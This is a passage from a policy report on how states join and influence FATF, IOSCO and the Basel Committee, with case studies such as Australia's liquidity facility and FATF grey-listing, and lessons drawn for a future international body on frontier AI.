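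Korea joined FATF in October 2009 and India in June 2010, both within about fifteen months of their invitations to the Basel Committee. Indonesia was invited to Basel in June 2009 but did not join FATF, which unlike Basel examines candidates before admitting them, until fourteen years later, in October 2023. It was the last G20 country to join.

Indonesia's case also shows that the examination leaves room for political judgement. The plenary approved Indonesia's evaluation in February 2023 but did not admit the country. In its summary of that meeting, FATF (2023) said Indonesia would continue working to meet the membership requirements. Indonesia then followed an action plan for eight months. When the plenary admitted it in October, some items were still unfinished, and FATF cited the country's "strong political commitment" to completing them. A candidate therefore needs persuasive ministers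 and friendly members as well as good laws, especially since the plenary decides by consensus and one determined opponent could hold up an admission.

President Joko Widodo hoped that FATF membership would improve perceptions of Indonesia's financial system and strengthen investors' confidence, according to *Indonesia Becomes Full Member of FATF* (2023) by Indonesia's Cabinet Secretariat. Walter found little evidence that investors reward countries merely for belonging to the Basel Committee or the Financial Stability Board. FATF could be different, because banks pay close attention to its public lists. But better controls on illicit money, rather than membership itself, would reassure banks, and a country can adopt those controls without being a member.

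FATF can also suspend members, as it did with Russia in February 2023 over its war in Ukraine. FATF's president at the time, Raja Kumar, said no member had been suspended before and that Russia was "effectively sidelined", as reported in Dawn's *FATF suspends Russia's membership over Ukraine war*. The suspension was still in force in February 2026. Russia had met the technical criteria when it passed its evaluation twenty years earlier, but this did not protect it from a political decision.

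### FATF's regional bodies

Most countries take part in FATF through one of nine regional bodies. Kenya, for instance, belongs to the group for Eastern and Southern Africa. These bodies carry out peer reviews of their members and attend FATF's plenary as associate members. Transparency International's *The FATF process and low and middle income countries* explains that poorer countries can attend the plenary through their regional body and comment on draft standards in public consultations.

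This gives a government some access to information and a chance to object, but its delegates share their region's place with many neighbours. FATF has recently tried to improve the arrangement. Its Guest Initiative brings individual non-member jurisdictions into the plenary, and FATF (2025) reported that new ones were taking part. In February 2026 the plenary agreed measures to increase the regional bodies' "voice and participation" (FATF, 2026). Neither change gives guests or the regional bodies' members full membership of FATF.

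The regional bodies help FATF too. Money launderers can move funds through any country with weak controls, so standards that applied to only 38 countries would be easy to avoid.

### IOSCO: easy to join, harder to draft

IOSCO brings together securities regulators from about 130 jurisdictions. According to the financial news service Mondo Visione, its Presidents' Committee consists of the heads of all ordinary and associate members. A country could have nominal equality in IOSCO long before the Basel Committee admitted any developing country.

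Before 2009, a Technical Committee developed most of IOSCO's regulatory initiatives. Its members came from the G7 countries, Australia, Hong Kong, Mexico, the Netherlands, Spain and Switzerland. Developing countries inside IOSCO complained about their limited influence, much as countries outside the Basel Committee did.

On 19 February 2009, three weeks before Basel's first round of expansion, IOSCO (2009) announced that its Technical Committee had invited the regulators of Brazil, China and India to join. The committee's chairman, Kathleen Casey, said that the composition of such organisations had to reflect the changing financial system. *IOSCO adds major emerging markets to prominent committee* (Langton, 2009) reports that the three were chosen for their capital markets and the development of their regulatory systems. They were already members of IOSCO, but had not been on the Technical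 Committee.

In May 2012 IOSCO reorganised its Technical Committee, which had 18 member agencies the year before, into a 34-member board with more emerging economies. Most IOSCO members are still outside the board.

### A memorandum that changed national laws

IOSCO's other condition is that a regulator must be able to help its counterparts abroad. Suppose a trader in Paris buys shares on inside information through an account in another country. The French regulator needs the bank and brokerage records and the name of the account's real owner. If secrecy laws prevent that country's regulator from handing them over, the investigation may end.

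In 2002 IOSCO created a multilateral memorandum under which regulators agree to exchange such information. Signatories must ensure that no domestic secrecy law blocks the exchange (IOSCO, 2022), so governments with strict bank secrecy had to amend their laws before their regulator could sign. Only eight regulators signed in the first year. By 2010, 67 had signed, and another 43 jurisdictions had completed the checks but still had obstacles to remove, according to Investment Executive's *Six more countries join fight against cross border market misconduct*.

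In 2013 IOSCO gave regulators an incentive to sign by resolving to gradually restrict non-signatories' part in key decisions, according to the law firm CMS's *IOSCO* (2013). The measures included suspending their voting rights, according to Markets Media's *Iosco tightens cross border cooperation*. At that point 97 of 125 eligible members had signed. The number reached 129 in 2022 and 131 by February 2026, according to IOSCO's *2026 Work Program* (2026). A regulator now has to sign to qualify for full membership.

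It is hard to tell how much the 2013 penalties contributed. Thirty regulators signed the memorandum in the three years before the resolution, compared with 32 in the nine years after it. The later signatories may have been harder cases, or fewer regulators may have been left to sign. The memorandum's effect on conduct is clearer, because regulators made 56 requests for information under it in 2003 and 5,532 in 2021.

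IOSCO raised the standard again in 2017 with an enhanced memorandum that requires further enforcement powers. Existing signatories can keep the old version, but IOSCO wants all of them to move to the new one eventually. A country that has already changed its laws to meet the old standard may have to change them again.

### What these routes would mean for frontier AI

No frontier AI body has membership rules to study yet, but a state can get some idea of what it might have to do from the costs and delays of joining Basel, FATF and IOSCO.

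| Body | Cost to the entrant | Time taken | Conditions for a similar route in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basel Committee | Little at entry, but many entrants had applied rules written by others for years | Four to seven months after the G20's call, following years of failed requests | A crisis, and a place in the forum that leaders use to respond |
| FATF | New laws and enforcement, a ministerial commitment and a published evaluation | Up to three years to bring key laws into line; fourteen years between Indonesia's Basel invitation and its FATF entry | Published criteria that do not require a frontier developer |
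| IOSCO | Power to share information despite domestic secrecy laws | Three months for three large markets to join the inner committee; years for some regulators to sign the memorandum | A founding group that needs information from many countries |

The Basel route would suit countries like Korea and Canada only if leaders responded to an AI crisis through a forum such as the G20, to which both belong. But in 2009 the United States also had a commercial reason to want other countries on the Basel Committee, since foreign banks could have gained from tighter American rules. Most non-frontier states have no AI developer that could gain from tighter American rules. A country with large data centres might be an exception, if American companies could escape strict rules by training models there. The United States would then want that country's agreement, although it might use export controls to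 get it rather than offer a seat.

FATF's route looks fairer, since a candidate knows what it has to do, but the word "strategically" is open to interpretation. If the founders of an AI body counted only frontier developers, states without them would not qualify, whereas several middle powers would if chip production, computing power or the ability to test models also counted. A state that wants to join later therefore has a strong interest in the first draft of the criteria, though it may not yet have a part in writing them.

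Of the three routes, IOSCO's is the most likely to be open to many states. An AI body would need reports of accidents and misuse from every country where people use the models, and a country that kept its reports secret would leave the other members less informed. But a government can share only the reports it collects, and half the middle powers that Schwab and colleagues studied have no incident-reporting requirement of their own. They could pass a law now that requires reporting and lets their regulator share the reports abroad. That might qualify them for membership, but probably not for a seat on the drafting committee. Brazil, China and India got onto IOSCO's because they had large markets as well as capable regulators.

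## What newer members changed in the Basel rules

Fourteen jurisdictions joined the Basel Committee in 2009, just as it was rewriting its rules after the financial crisis. The new rules, Basel III, raised capital requirements and added two liquidity ratios. Because the committee decides by consensus, a new member could in principle hold up any proposal it disliked. The newcomers obtained an exception for countries with little government debt, and they were on the winning side in disputes over trade finance and government bonds. India's broader objections to the amount of capital banks must hold had almost no effect.

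### Australia's shortage of government debt

Australia is the clearest case of a new member changing a Basel rule. But it was a rich country with experienced supervisors, so a typical newcomer may have less influence.

The rule in question was the liquidity coverage ratio. Banks take deposits that customers can withdraw at once and turn them into loans that borrowers repay over years. If many customers withdraw together, even a sound bank can run out of cash. A bank that meets the ratio should get through 30 days of such stress:

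liquidity coverage ratio = high-quality liquid assets ÷ net cash outflows over 30 days of stress

The ratio must normally be at least 100%. Regulators, rather than banks, set the share of each type of funding that is assumed to leave. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *The Basel III Liquidity Reforms in Australia* (2015) lists the Australian rates, which include 5% for the most stable insured deposits and 100% for some short-term borrowing from financial markets. Suppose a bank has A$100 billion of these deposits, A$10 billion of this market borrowing and A$3 billion due from its own borrowers that month. It would need A$12 billion of liquid assets to cover assumed outflows of A$15 billion, less the A$3 billion coming in.

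In most countries the bulk of those assets would be government bonds, but Australia had too few. Guy Debelle, then an assistant governor of the Reserve Bank of Australia, gave the figures in *The Committed Liquidity Facility* (2011). Federal government debt was about 15% of GDP and state debt about 12%. The banking system was about 185% of GDP, and the new ratio might require liquid assets worth a fifth of that, or 37% of GDP. At that level, Australian banks would have fallen short even if they had bought every government bond in the country.

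The banks also could not realistically buy all the bonds. Foreign investors held much of the debt and cared little about its price, so they were unlikely to sell. If the banks had bought most of the rest, the bonds would have traded too little to remain liquid. According to InvestSMART, Debelle put the banks' holdings at about A$130 billion, roughly A$300 billion less than they needed.

The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises the banks, and the Reserve Bank both sat on the Basel sub-committee that worked on the problem for several months. Banking Day's *Basel and Australia reach liquidity deal* reports that Singapore and Saudi Arabia, which also joined in 2009, had the same shortage. There were several possible solutions, each with a drawback:

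- Banks could hold foreign governments' bonds, but they would then take on exchange-rate risk.
- Banks could hold highly rated mortgage securities, but few people traded these in Australia. Other banks had issued many of them, so trouble at one bank could spread to the rest.
- Banks could keep much larger deposits at the Reserve Bank. The Reserve Bank would then need assets to match, which were just as scarce, and could find it harder to control short-term interest rates.
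- The government could borrow more than it needed. The Reserve Bank's governor, Glenn Stevens, put the amount at "a few hundred billion dollars" in Banking Day's *Stevens defends liquidity facility*. Debelle thought it perverse for a bank rule to dictate a government's debt strategy.

The committee published its liquidity framework on 16 December 2010. It also allowed countries with a proven shortage to let a bank count a lending commitment from its central bank towards the ratio. APRA and the Reserve Bank announced the Australian arrangement the next day, in APRA's *Australian implementation of global liquidity standards* (2010).

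### How the liquidity facility worked

The Committed Liquidity Facility opened in January 2015, when the ratio took effect in Australia. It worked in four steps:

1. APRA estimated how much liquidity a bank needed and how much government debt it could reasonably hold.
2. If the bank had taken "all reasonable steps" to reduce the gap, APRA let it cover the rest with a commitment from the Reserve Bank.
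3. The bank paid a fee of 0.15% a year on the whole commitment, whether or not it borrowed anything.
4. In an emergency, the bank could hand over other securities in exchange for cash, and pay interest at 0.25 percentage points above the Reserve Bank's target rate.

The securities could include packages of the bank's own mortgages. To protect itself, the Reserve Bank would lend only A$100 against A$122 of these.

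The fee had to leave Australian banks with the same incentives as foreign banks that could buy government bonds. Debelle explained that market prices implied a charge of less than 0.10% in normal times, but that markets had underpriced liquidity before the crisis, which was a reason to set the fee higher. Banks could also leave money at the Reserve Bank, where it earned 0.25 percentage points less than the target rate, and they might have moved large sums there if the fee had approached that level. The Reserve Bank chose a fee between the two levels.

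For 2015, the Reserve Bank judged that banks could reasonably hold A$175 billion of government debt. APRA set the facility at about A$275 billion to cover the remaining need and a small buffer. At 0.15%, that commitment cost the banks about A$410 million a year.

The exception shrank as government debt grew. By 2016 the total was A$245 billion, according to Banking Day's *Down, down*. The Reserve Bank later found that banks had consistently overestimated their future outflows and held fewer liquid securities than they could have, so it decided to raise the fee in stages to 0.20%, according to Banking Day's *RBA weans banks off CLF*.

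In September 2021, after a year of heavy government borrowing, APRA told banks to stop relying on the Committed Liquidity Facility by the end of 2022. The facility then totalled about A$140 billion. It fell to A$102 billion in January 2022 and to zero a year later, according to APRA's *Aggregate Committed Liquidity Facility* (2022 and 2023).

This history suggests that the exception was more than a favour to Australian banks. It lasted only as long as the shortage. APRA's *Post-implementation review of the Basel III liquidity reforms* (2022) found that liquid assets, including the facility, rose from 6% of bank assets before the crisis to between 15% and 20% once the ratio applied. Basel's peer reviewers gave Australia's version of the ratio their highest grade in 2017.

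The case easily meets most of the conditions for influence, with the draft standard as the baseline. The Australian Treasury (2010) said that other countries had developed the alternative because Australia lacked enough government debt to meet the standards "as originally drafted". The text changed after months of talks in which Australian officials took part, and the Reserve Bank and the banks then acted on the new version. The Treasury's explanation is a government's own account, but the sequence of events supports it.

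It is less certain that the exception depended on Australia alone. Singapore or Saudi Arabia might have obtained it instead, and Mondaq's *RBA measures for Basel III liquidity standards* also names Denmark as a country with little government debt. It is safer to credit the newer members as a group, because the shortage of government debt did not affect most of the established members, who could have left the problem for later without pressure from the newer ones.

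### Trade finance

Emerging economies also wanted lower capital requirements for trade finance, the bank credit and guarantees that support imports and exports. Suppose a textile company in a poor country orders machinery from Germany. The German exporter does not know the buyer, so the buyer's bank issues a letter of credit, a promise to pay once the exporter presents the right shipping documents. If the exporter does not trust that bank, a larger bank can confirm the letter by adding its own promise. The larger bank could then lose money if the buyer's bank fails to pay.

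Basel's rules require capital against that risk. Under the standardized approach, in which supervisors set the risk weights, a claim on a bank could not have a lower weight than a claim on that bank's government. The Center for Global Development's *Making Basel III Work for Emerging Markets and Developing Economies* (2019) explains that this "sovereign floor" would have given claims on banks in low-income countries a weight of 100%.

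If a bank merited a risk weight of 20% on its own record, another bank would need $16,000 of capital to confirm its $1 million letter of credit, assuming a minimum capital ratio of 8% and counting the full amount as exposure. The floor would raise the weight to 100% and the capital required to $80,000, and the confirming bank would pass on some of the cost or turn the business away.

In October 2011 the Basel Committee waived the floor for confirmed letters of credit. The technical case was good because these instruments are short-term, are backed by goods and rarely default. The case also had powerful supporters. Walter reports that European members and major development banks shared the emerging countries' concerns. The Center for Global Development adds that the committee consulted the World Trade Organization and the industry.

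The newer members had asked for the change, and the revised text came closer to what they requested. But European banks also wanted the change for their own reasons, so it is hard to tell how much the newer members contributed.

The effect on lending is even harder to find. American banks' trade finance for emerging and developing economies declined from 2013, while those economies' trade was growing. The decline might have been steeper without the waiver, but nobody can observe that. Bankers quoted in GlobalCapital's *Banks say Basel III still threatens trade finance* expected Basel III to damage the market despite the committee's concessions.

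A later reform also threatened to undo some of the gain. Large banks mostly calculate the risk of trade finance with their own models. In 2017 the committee set an "output floor", which prevents a bank's models from reducing its total risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of the standardized figure. If the standardized approach gives $100 billion and a bank's models give $60 billion, the bank must use $72.5 billion. At a capital ratio of 8%, its required capital rises from $4.8 billion to $5.8 billion. The Center for Global Development reports that global banks have warned this could make trade finance less profitable. So a country that wins a concession has to keep watching later negotiations, even when the subject of that concession is not on the agenda.

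### Government bonds, where blocking was enough

After the crisis, some members wanted banks to hold capital against their own governments' bonds. Basel's rules had long let national authorities give domestic government debt in the local currency a risk weight of zero, so banks need no capital for it under the risk-based rules. With a risk weight of 20% and a capital ratio of 8%, a bank with $10 billion of such bonds would need $160 million of capital.

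The change would have raised governments' borrowing costs, especially in countries where local banks buy much of the debt. Several advanced and emerging members opposed it. In December 2017 the committee acknowledged that it had no consensus, so national authorities could keep the weight at zero.

In a body that works by consensus, blocking a new rule is easier than passing one, because opponents do not have to agree on an alternative or draft any text. The advanced countries that opposed the proposal could therefore have blocked it without the emerging members, so the outcome is weak evidence of what those members can do by themselves.

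The veto in Basel also left part of the problem in place, because it could not change the models of Spanish or American parent banks. Walter notes that foreign subsidiaries of global banks often use internal models that assign a positive risk weight to emerging countries' government debt. Where those subsidiaries hold a large share of the market, as in Mexico, this may raise the government's borrowing costs.

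### India's complaint

Indian officials had much less success with their objections to the overall level of capital, and the committee raised the ratios despite them. Duvvuri Subbarao, governor of the Reserve Bank of India from 2008 to 2013, argued that higher ratios would slow growth in emerging economies. Companies there depend heavily on bank loans, and banks that must hold more capital may lend less or charge more. He thought the new standards addressed the problems of advanced economies but would apply to everyone.

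India also objected to the rules on total loss-absorbing capacity, which require the largest global banks to have enough equity and suitable debt to cover their losses if they fail. The rules apply to the parent bank but can affect its business in other countries. In 2014, S. S. Mundra, a deputy governor of the Reserve Bank of India, said that emerging members disagreed with most advanced members about these effects, but the emerging members got little of what they wanted.

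In a 2017 book, Subbarao blamed the way the committee worked. He wrote that advanced economies usually settled a deal among themselves before a meeting and presented it for approval almost as a finished decision, which left emerging markets with "a vote but not a voice". His predecessor, Y. V. Reddy, had also complained that North America and Europe dominated the process, but Reddy left office before India joined the committee, so his complaint is not evidence about what membership achieves.

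N. S. Vishwanathan, who became a deputy governor in 2016, disagreed with both of them. He said in 2017 that conditions were slowly changing and that emerging economies' views were being heard "to an extent". This modest claim is compatible with Subbarao's account if the committee improved after 2013. The two men also had different incentives. Subbarao published his criticism after leaving office, when he could speak freely but might also want to explain his defeats. Vishwanathan still had to work with the committee. Walter points out that a regulator who calls Basel's rules unfair also gives an argument to politicians at home who want weaker supervision.

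India's conduct suggests that the complaint was less serious than it sounded. India stayed on the committee and adopted Basel III, and the Reserve Bank of India set some capital requirements slightly above the international minimum. The central bank evidently thought Indian banks could meet the minimum. The Indian government argued that the extra requirements would hurt small businesses, but by then the dispute was mainly between the government and its own central bank.

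### Early drafts and informal contacts

The political scientist Ranjit Lall offers an explanation for why late objections fail. In the negotiations for Basel II, the accord that preceded the crisis, large banks wanted to use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed. Lall writes in *Reforming Global Banking Standards* that their lobby group, the Institute of International Finance, had close personal ties to the committee's leaders and began pressing for this in 1997. The committee's first consultation paper, in 1999, covered the idea in a few paragraphs, and the second, in January 2001, contained a full specification.

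Emerging economies then raised concerns about the proposals. The Reserve Bank of India warned that banks unable to use the advanced models would face a significant increase in capital charges. China's central bank said the proposals mainly suited large, complex banks in rich countries, and the Banking Council of South Africa feared that smaller banks could not afford the necessary systems. A 2006 impact study supported these concerns, estimating that capital requirements would fall by up to 26.7% for banks using the advanced models but rise by 1.7% for those on the standardized approach.

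These objections came too late. When five large emerging markets protested at a private meeting in Cape Town in 2002, the committee's chairman, William McDonough, accused them of trying to "derail the whole process". The approaches to credit risk changed very little between the 2001 paper and the final accord of 2004.

Lall, in *Timing as a source of regulatory influence*, draws a general theory with two parts from this history. First, regulators need technical help, so they talk informally with the few people who can provide it, and those people hear about new rules before others do. Second, officials and experts then spend months or years on a draft that may run to hundreds of pages, and the more work they have done, the less willing they are to start again.

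The theory explains Subbarao's experience, because a member can have a seat and still miss the conversations in which others prepare the first draft. The members who joined in 2009 had little time to build the contacts needed for those conversations, since they arrived "in the middle of developing Basel III", the committee's secretary general said in American Banker's *Basel III point man answers critics of the capital rules*.

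The Australian case fits the theory fairly well. The committee published its first proposals for the new liquidity ratios in December 2009, nine months after inviting Australia to join. Governors and heads of supervision were still revising the definition of liquid assets in July 2010, according to the text reprinted by ForexLive. Australia was therefore asking for changes to a recent draft.

But timing cannot be the whole explanation. In September 2001, well after the second Basel II paper, the committee dropped a planned capital charge on credit derivatives because the industry's trade association objected. It also kept reducing the capital required for securitized loans until 2004. Lall treats these as further successes for groups that arrived early, but they also show that the committee would change a late draft for people it trusted. His evidence is also mostly about banks and their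 lobbyists, so applying it to governments requires some caution.

Thin data and small staffs also limited many newcomers' influence. Regulators from one emerging member told Walter that they lacked detailed figures on individual banks and so could not participate fully in some technical working groups. Delegates who think a proposal would harm their country's banks need to show by how much, preferably before others have finished their own calculations. Australia could do this because two capable agencies had the numbers. Even to use the exception Australia obtained, a country must demonstrate its shortage with quantitative information, according to the Basel text reproduced in the Saudi central bank's *Principles for Assessing Eligibility for Alternative Liquidity Approaches (ALA)*.

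### Learning in place of influence

None of the newer members left the committee or threatened to leave in the decade after 2009, although many seem to get little of what they want. Walter again attributes their loyalty to learning, and argues that many implicitly accept limited influence in return for it.

Some of what newer members learn is technical. South Africa's central bank said its peer reviewers' comments were a "key driver" of improvements to its rules, and India and Turkey amended several regulations during their reviews. Membership also lets officials watch for financial trouble in the United States and Europe. This mattered more after the financial crisis because emerging countries had lost some confidence in the IMF's ability to spot such trouble.

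Walter's argument implies that the dominance of rich countries, which limits a newcomer's influence, also makes membership more useful to it. As a country's supervisors become more capable, they should have less to learn and more reason to demand a say. China seems to be moving in that direction. Its officials told Walter that they still valued the committee's advice but had become more confident of shaping its decisions.

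Walter draws on public documents and off-the-record interviews, many of them conducted in February and May 2019. Anonymity probably made the officials more candid, but it prevents readers from checking who said what or how many disagreed. Readers can check the public documents, but officials are less candid in them. All nine emerging members' replies to their peer reviews were positive in the passages he quotes, but regulators rarely criticize their reviewers in official replies. Officials are also more comfortable saying "We learn a great deal" than admitting that nobody listens to them.

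Still, the regulations were amended, and the explanation accounts for India's behaviour better than a theory based on influence alone. Learning may also lead to influence later, if the officials who learned the technical language help write the drafts.

### National discretion

Newer members also had less need to win arguments in Basel because they could adjust so much at home. National discretion clauses let each state choose how to apply part of an international standard. Walter counted 22 uses of the term "national discretion" in the committee's 2017 text on Basel III. The clauses cover, among other things, the risk weight on domestic government debt and the treatment of banks' reserves at the central bank.

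Countries have even more freedom in choosing which banks the rules cover. The committee's standards are for "internationally active banks", a term it has deliberately never defined, so each country decides which banks qualify. The United States can apply Basel III to a small number of its largest banks, while the EU applies it to almost all of its banks. Russia has stricter requirements for its larger "universal" banks than for its "basic" ones. Countries outside the committee can make similar choices when they adopt the rules.

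Members also differ in how quickly they implement standards. In May 2019, the average emerging member had yet to start work on about as many standards as the United States, and on fewer than Australia. Mexico and China were the furthest behind. A country that dislikes a standard can therefore delay implementing it, although peer reviewers will notice.

This freedom makes agreement easier, since a government can accept a text that does not suit it and adapt the text later. In 2017 the chairman of Indonesia's financial regulator said the regulator would "always prioritize national interests" when it implemented international standards. He was talking about the zero risk weight on government bonds, which most other countries also use.

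But if every country can use its discretion to soften the parts it finds inconvenient, the standard protects everyone less, and a supervisor in one country cannot be sure what "compliant" means in another. Some regulators do not want much discretion, because they can resist domestic pressure more easily if they can tell a minister that the rule is fixed. After earlier banking crises, reformers in countries such as Korea, Thailand and Indonesia used Basel's standards to overcome opposition from domestic interests.

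### Which requests succeed

The requests that succeeded differed from those that failed mainly in what they would have cost the other members.

| Request | Scope | Support from established members | Could an exception satisfy it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another way to meet the liquidity ratio | Countries short of liquid assets | Not needed for a veto or a majority, but they had to consent | Yes | Committee added an alternative |
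| Lower capital for trade finance | One type of credit | European members | Yes, for specified instruments | Committee waived the sovereign floor |
| No compulsory capital for domestic government debt | One type of asset | Several advanced members | Yes, through national discretion | Committee left the rule unchanged |
| Lower overall capital ratios | All banks under the standard | Not enough to change the result | No, if the aim was a lower minimum | Committee raised the ratios |
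| Changes to loss-absorbing rules because of effects abroad | The largest global banks | Most advanced members disagreed | Not easily, since the rules bind foreign parents | India got little satisfaction |

Australia's exception had almost no effect on Germany or Japan, because their banks still had to meet the ordinary rule. India's request would have lowered the minimum for everyone and weakened the reform that the G20 had ordered. Established members were willing to grant an exception to keep a new member's support, but not to abandon their main aim.

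The formal veto was of little use to India in these circumstances, because by using it India would have risked being blamed for wrecking a reform that most of the G20 wanted. For this reason, Walter describes emerging members' power as a collective veto. A refusal is much more credible when several governments share it, and even more credible when one of them is an established member.

The case for a narrow, technical request is also easier to prove. Officials can measure a shortage of bonds or the default rate on letters of credit, whereas estimates of how capital ratios affect India's growth depend on disputed forecasts. China's wish to rename the Financial Stability Board's report on "shadow banking" was narrower still. The board now calls the subject "non-bank financial intermediation", though this has not necessarily changed anyone's conduct. Walter thinks China's patience may have helped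 bring about the new name.

These patterns are tentative because they rest on only five main cases. The successful requests had several advantages, so we cannot tell whether the trade finance request would have succeeded without European support. It is also easy to credit newer members with changes that merely suited them. In January 2013 the committee allowed local credit-rating scales for some liquid assets, according to BIS's *Complete set of agreed changes*. This helps countries whose companies lack international ratings, but it does not show that those countries secured the change. The wider move away from banks' internal models also helped less sophisticated banking systems, but the failure of those models in the crisis is enough to explain it.

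Some requests are still broad. Vera Songwe, a non-resident senior fellow at Brookings, has urged the G20 to reform Basel III so that emerging economies can borrow more cheaply. On this record, she would be more likely to succeed with a list of specific risk weights, and data showing that each is too high, than with a general case for reform.

Each of these successes relaxed a rule or kept one from becoming stricter, and none forced American or European banks to do more. States without frontier developers usually want the opposite from an AI body, which is stricter conduct by companies in other countries. An exemption wouldn't help them, because they have no developer to exempt. They might still win a small addition to a common standard. Korea, for example, could ask for safety tests to include prompts in Korean, which would take a developer little extra work and could reveal failures that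 English tests miss. A request to delay every new model by six months would meet the same resistance as India's case for lower capital ratios.

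## How states without a vote resisted foreign rules

Members of a standard-setting body can ask for an exception while a rule is still a draft. Other governments usually encounter the rule only once it is finished, and may then face pressure to apply it from investors, foreign banks or a large foreign market. Some of these governments have still softened such rules or had their own rules accepted instead.

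### Why non-members adopt Basel standards

A country outside the Basel Committee has no duty to apply its standards, and the committee does not review how non-members use them. Most non-members apply them anyway. In a 2015 survey of 100 non-member jurisdictions, 90 were implementing at least part of Basel II or preparing to, and 81 were doing the same with Basel III, according to the Global Solutions Initiative's *Mind the Gap*.

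Emily Jones and Ngaire Woods of Oxford University and Thorsten Beck of Cass Business School led a project to find out why. *Navigating global banking standards in developing countries* (te Velde, 2019) reports that the team ran regressions on about 100 non-members and interviewed regulators, bankers and other experts for eleven case studies. The cases were Angola, Bolivia, Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan, Rwanda, Tanzania, Vietnam and the West African Economic and Monetary Union, which has a common banking commission.

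Poorer countries struggled with the Basel standards mainly because the standards were complex. Most of these countries already required more capital than Basel III does. But Basel II's simpler method for measuring credit risk, for example, relies on credit ratings, which only the largest companies have in many of these countries. The standards also deal at length with derivatives and market funding, which matter little to simple banking systems. They may neglect swings in commodity prices and foreign capital, which affect those systems more.

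Regulators adopted the Basel standards largely for reputational reasons. Politicians in Ghana, Kenya and Rwanda hoped to build financial centres and wanted to look sophisticated to foreign investors. In Nigeria, the large banks pressed for the standards because they were expanding abroad and had to reassure regulators there, while Nigeria's regulators worried about the weaker local banks. Vietnam was opening up to foreign banks and wanted standards that would make it easier to communicate with those banks' home supervisors. In West Africa, the IMF and fellow regulators encouraged the regional commission to adopt the standards, although the local banks did little business abroad and showed little enthusiasm.

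The researchers found less direct pressure from global banks and international institutions than earlier work had assumed. The IMF and the World Bank gave inconsistent advice, warning some countries against haste and encouraging others. Much of the pressure therefore came from what governments expected investors and foreign regulators to think. Governments may have overestimated these reactions, since Walter found little evidence that investors reward countries for sitting on the Basel Committee. However, adopting a standard is a different signal from joining the committee.

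The eleven cases responded very differently. Ethiopia did not implement Basel II or III. Bolivia, Kenya and Tanzania adopted only the parts they wanted, while Ghana, Pakistan, Rwanda and the West African union attempted much more. The project classed Angola, Nigeria and Vietnam as cases of "mock compliance", adopting rules on paper without really applying them.

States without a vote most often resist quietly, by adopting only parts of the standards. Fewer than 20% of non-members adopted the methods that let banks use their own risk models. The Philippines changed the risk weights on loans to small and medium-sized businesses so that banks had less reason to stop lending to them. Non-members have more freedom than members to make such changes because no peer reviewers assess the result. But officials, often in an agency with few staff, have to work through the standards, adapt them, and then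 explain to a minister why the local version falls short of "global best practice".

Adopting only some of the Basel rules protects a country's banks but doesn't change the standard, because a non-member that quietly ignores a rule gives the Basel Committee little reason to revise it. Basel II included a simplified approach to credit risk with developing countries in mind. The committee did not update it for Basel III, even though developing countries kept complaining about complexity in consultations.

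### How the grey list puts pressure on a country

FATF's standards are harder to ignore, because a non-member that does badly in its evaluation can be put on the grey list. The country first gets an observation period to improve. If serious weaknesses remain, the plenary, which meets three times a year, can list it. Experts from other countries then check its progress until the plenary agrees to remove it.

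Banks, rather than FATF, decide whether to keep doing business with a listed country. A small bank in Uganda normally pays a supplier in dollars through an account at a much larger foreign bank, known as a correspondent bank. The larger bank risks heavy penalties if it handles criminal money. When FATF lists Uganda, the larger bank's compliance rules may require extra checks on every Ugandan payment. If the checks cost more than the business earns, the bank may close the account, a practice specialists call "de-risking".

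The threat of listing is unusually credible because FATF's members lose very little when foreign banks withdraw from a small economy.

La Trobe University's *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024), a study for Germany's development agency, found that businesses and civil society groups in some countries also used the threat of economic harm to press their own governments to comply.

### What a listing costs

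The best-known estimate comes from the IMF paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021). Countries on the list often have other troubles that would put investors off, so Kida and Paetzold had to separate the effect of the listing from the effects of those troubles. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute all of them to the list.

Kida and Paetzold collected quarterly figures on capital flows for 89 mostly emerging and developing economies from 2000 to 2017. Missing data reduced the main analysis to 81, of which FATF had grey-listed 28. Many other things affect foreign investment, from exchange rates and credit ratings to American interest rates. Counting different versions and combinations of each, they had 2,842 possible control variables, far too many for an ordinary regression.

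They therefore used a machine-learning method called lasso, which fits a regression but adds a penalty for the size of each coefficient, so that variables which explain little drop out. They ran it once to find the variables that predict capital inflows and again to find those that predict grey-listing. Then they put every variable chosen in either round into an ordinary regression:

capital inflow as % of quarterly GDP = β × grey-listing + chosen controls + country effect + error

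The grey-listing variable equals 1 from three quarters before FATF's announcement to three quarters after it, because some investors act early and others late. The estimate of β was −7.6 (95% confidence interval −10.5 to −4.6). For a country with a GDP of $100 billion a year, or $25 billion a quarter, this is about $1.9 billion less foreign capital in a quarter. During the global financial crisis, only 25% of the emerging and developing countries in the data had a larger quarterly fall.

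The estimate is less solid than the narrow interval suggests. Listing episodes make up only about 0.7% of the observations. The result also varies with the window, from −4.8 with one quarter on either side of the announcement to −8.2 with four. In a simpler analysis of the same data, residents of listed countries also sent less money abroad, which offset part of the loss, and inflows recovered after the initial fall. Some earlier studies found little or no effect on bank flows, but another, by Collin, Cook and Soramaki, found that listed countries received 7–10% fewer payments from abroad.

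*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), a newer working paper from the Inter-American Development Bank, estimates a lower cost: inflows fall by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP, or $325–650 million for the same country. The figure is lower partly because the paper tries to separate the effect of the formal listing from what banks had already done during the evaluation. It also finds that inflows recover only 40–70% of the loss after a country leaves the list, perhaps because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended.

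The IMF figure is therefore better read as a high estimate than as the typical cost of a listing. Even the lower estimate is large enough to worry a finance minister. Neither study shows that listing reduces money laundering, so a country could bear the cost without making the world much safer.

### FATF's reforms of 2024 and 2025

In October 2024 FATF changed its criteria to "relieve pressures on least developed countries", in the words of FATF (2024). In the new round of evaluations, a country that performs badly will have priority for review only if it meets at least one of three conditions:

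- It is a member of FATF.
- The World Bank classes it as high-income, and it has more than two banks.
- Its financial sector has assets above $10 billion, measured by broad money (roughly cash plus bank deposits).

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) will not normally prioritise a country for review if the United Nations classes it as least developed, unless FATF agrees that the country poses a significant risk. Such a country may also get two years of observation to improve. FATF expects the change could halve the number of countries with low administrative capacity that it lists. The round of evaluations began in late 2025 and will last nearly six years, so it is too early to check whether this will happen.

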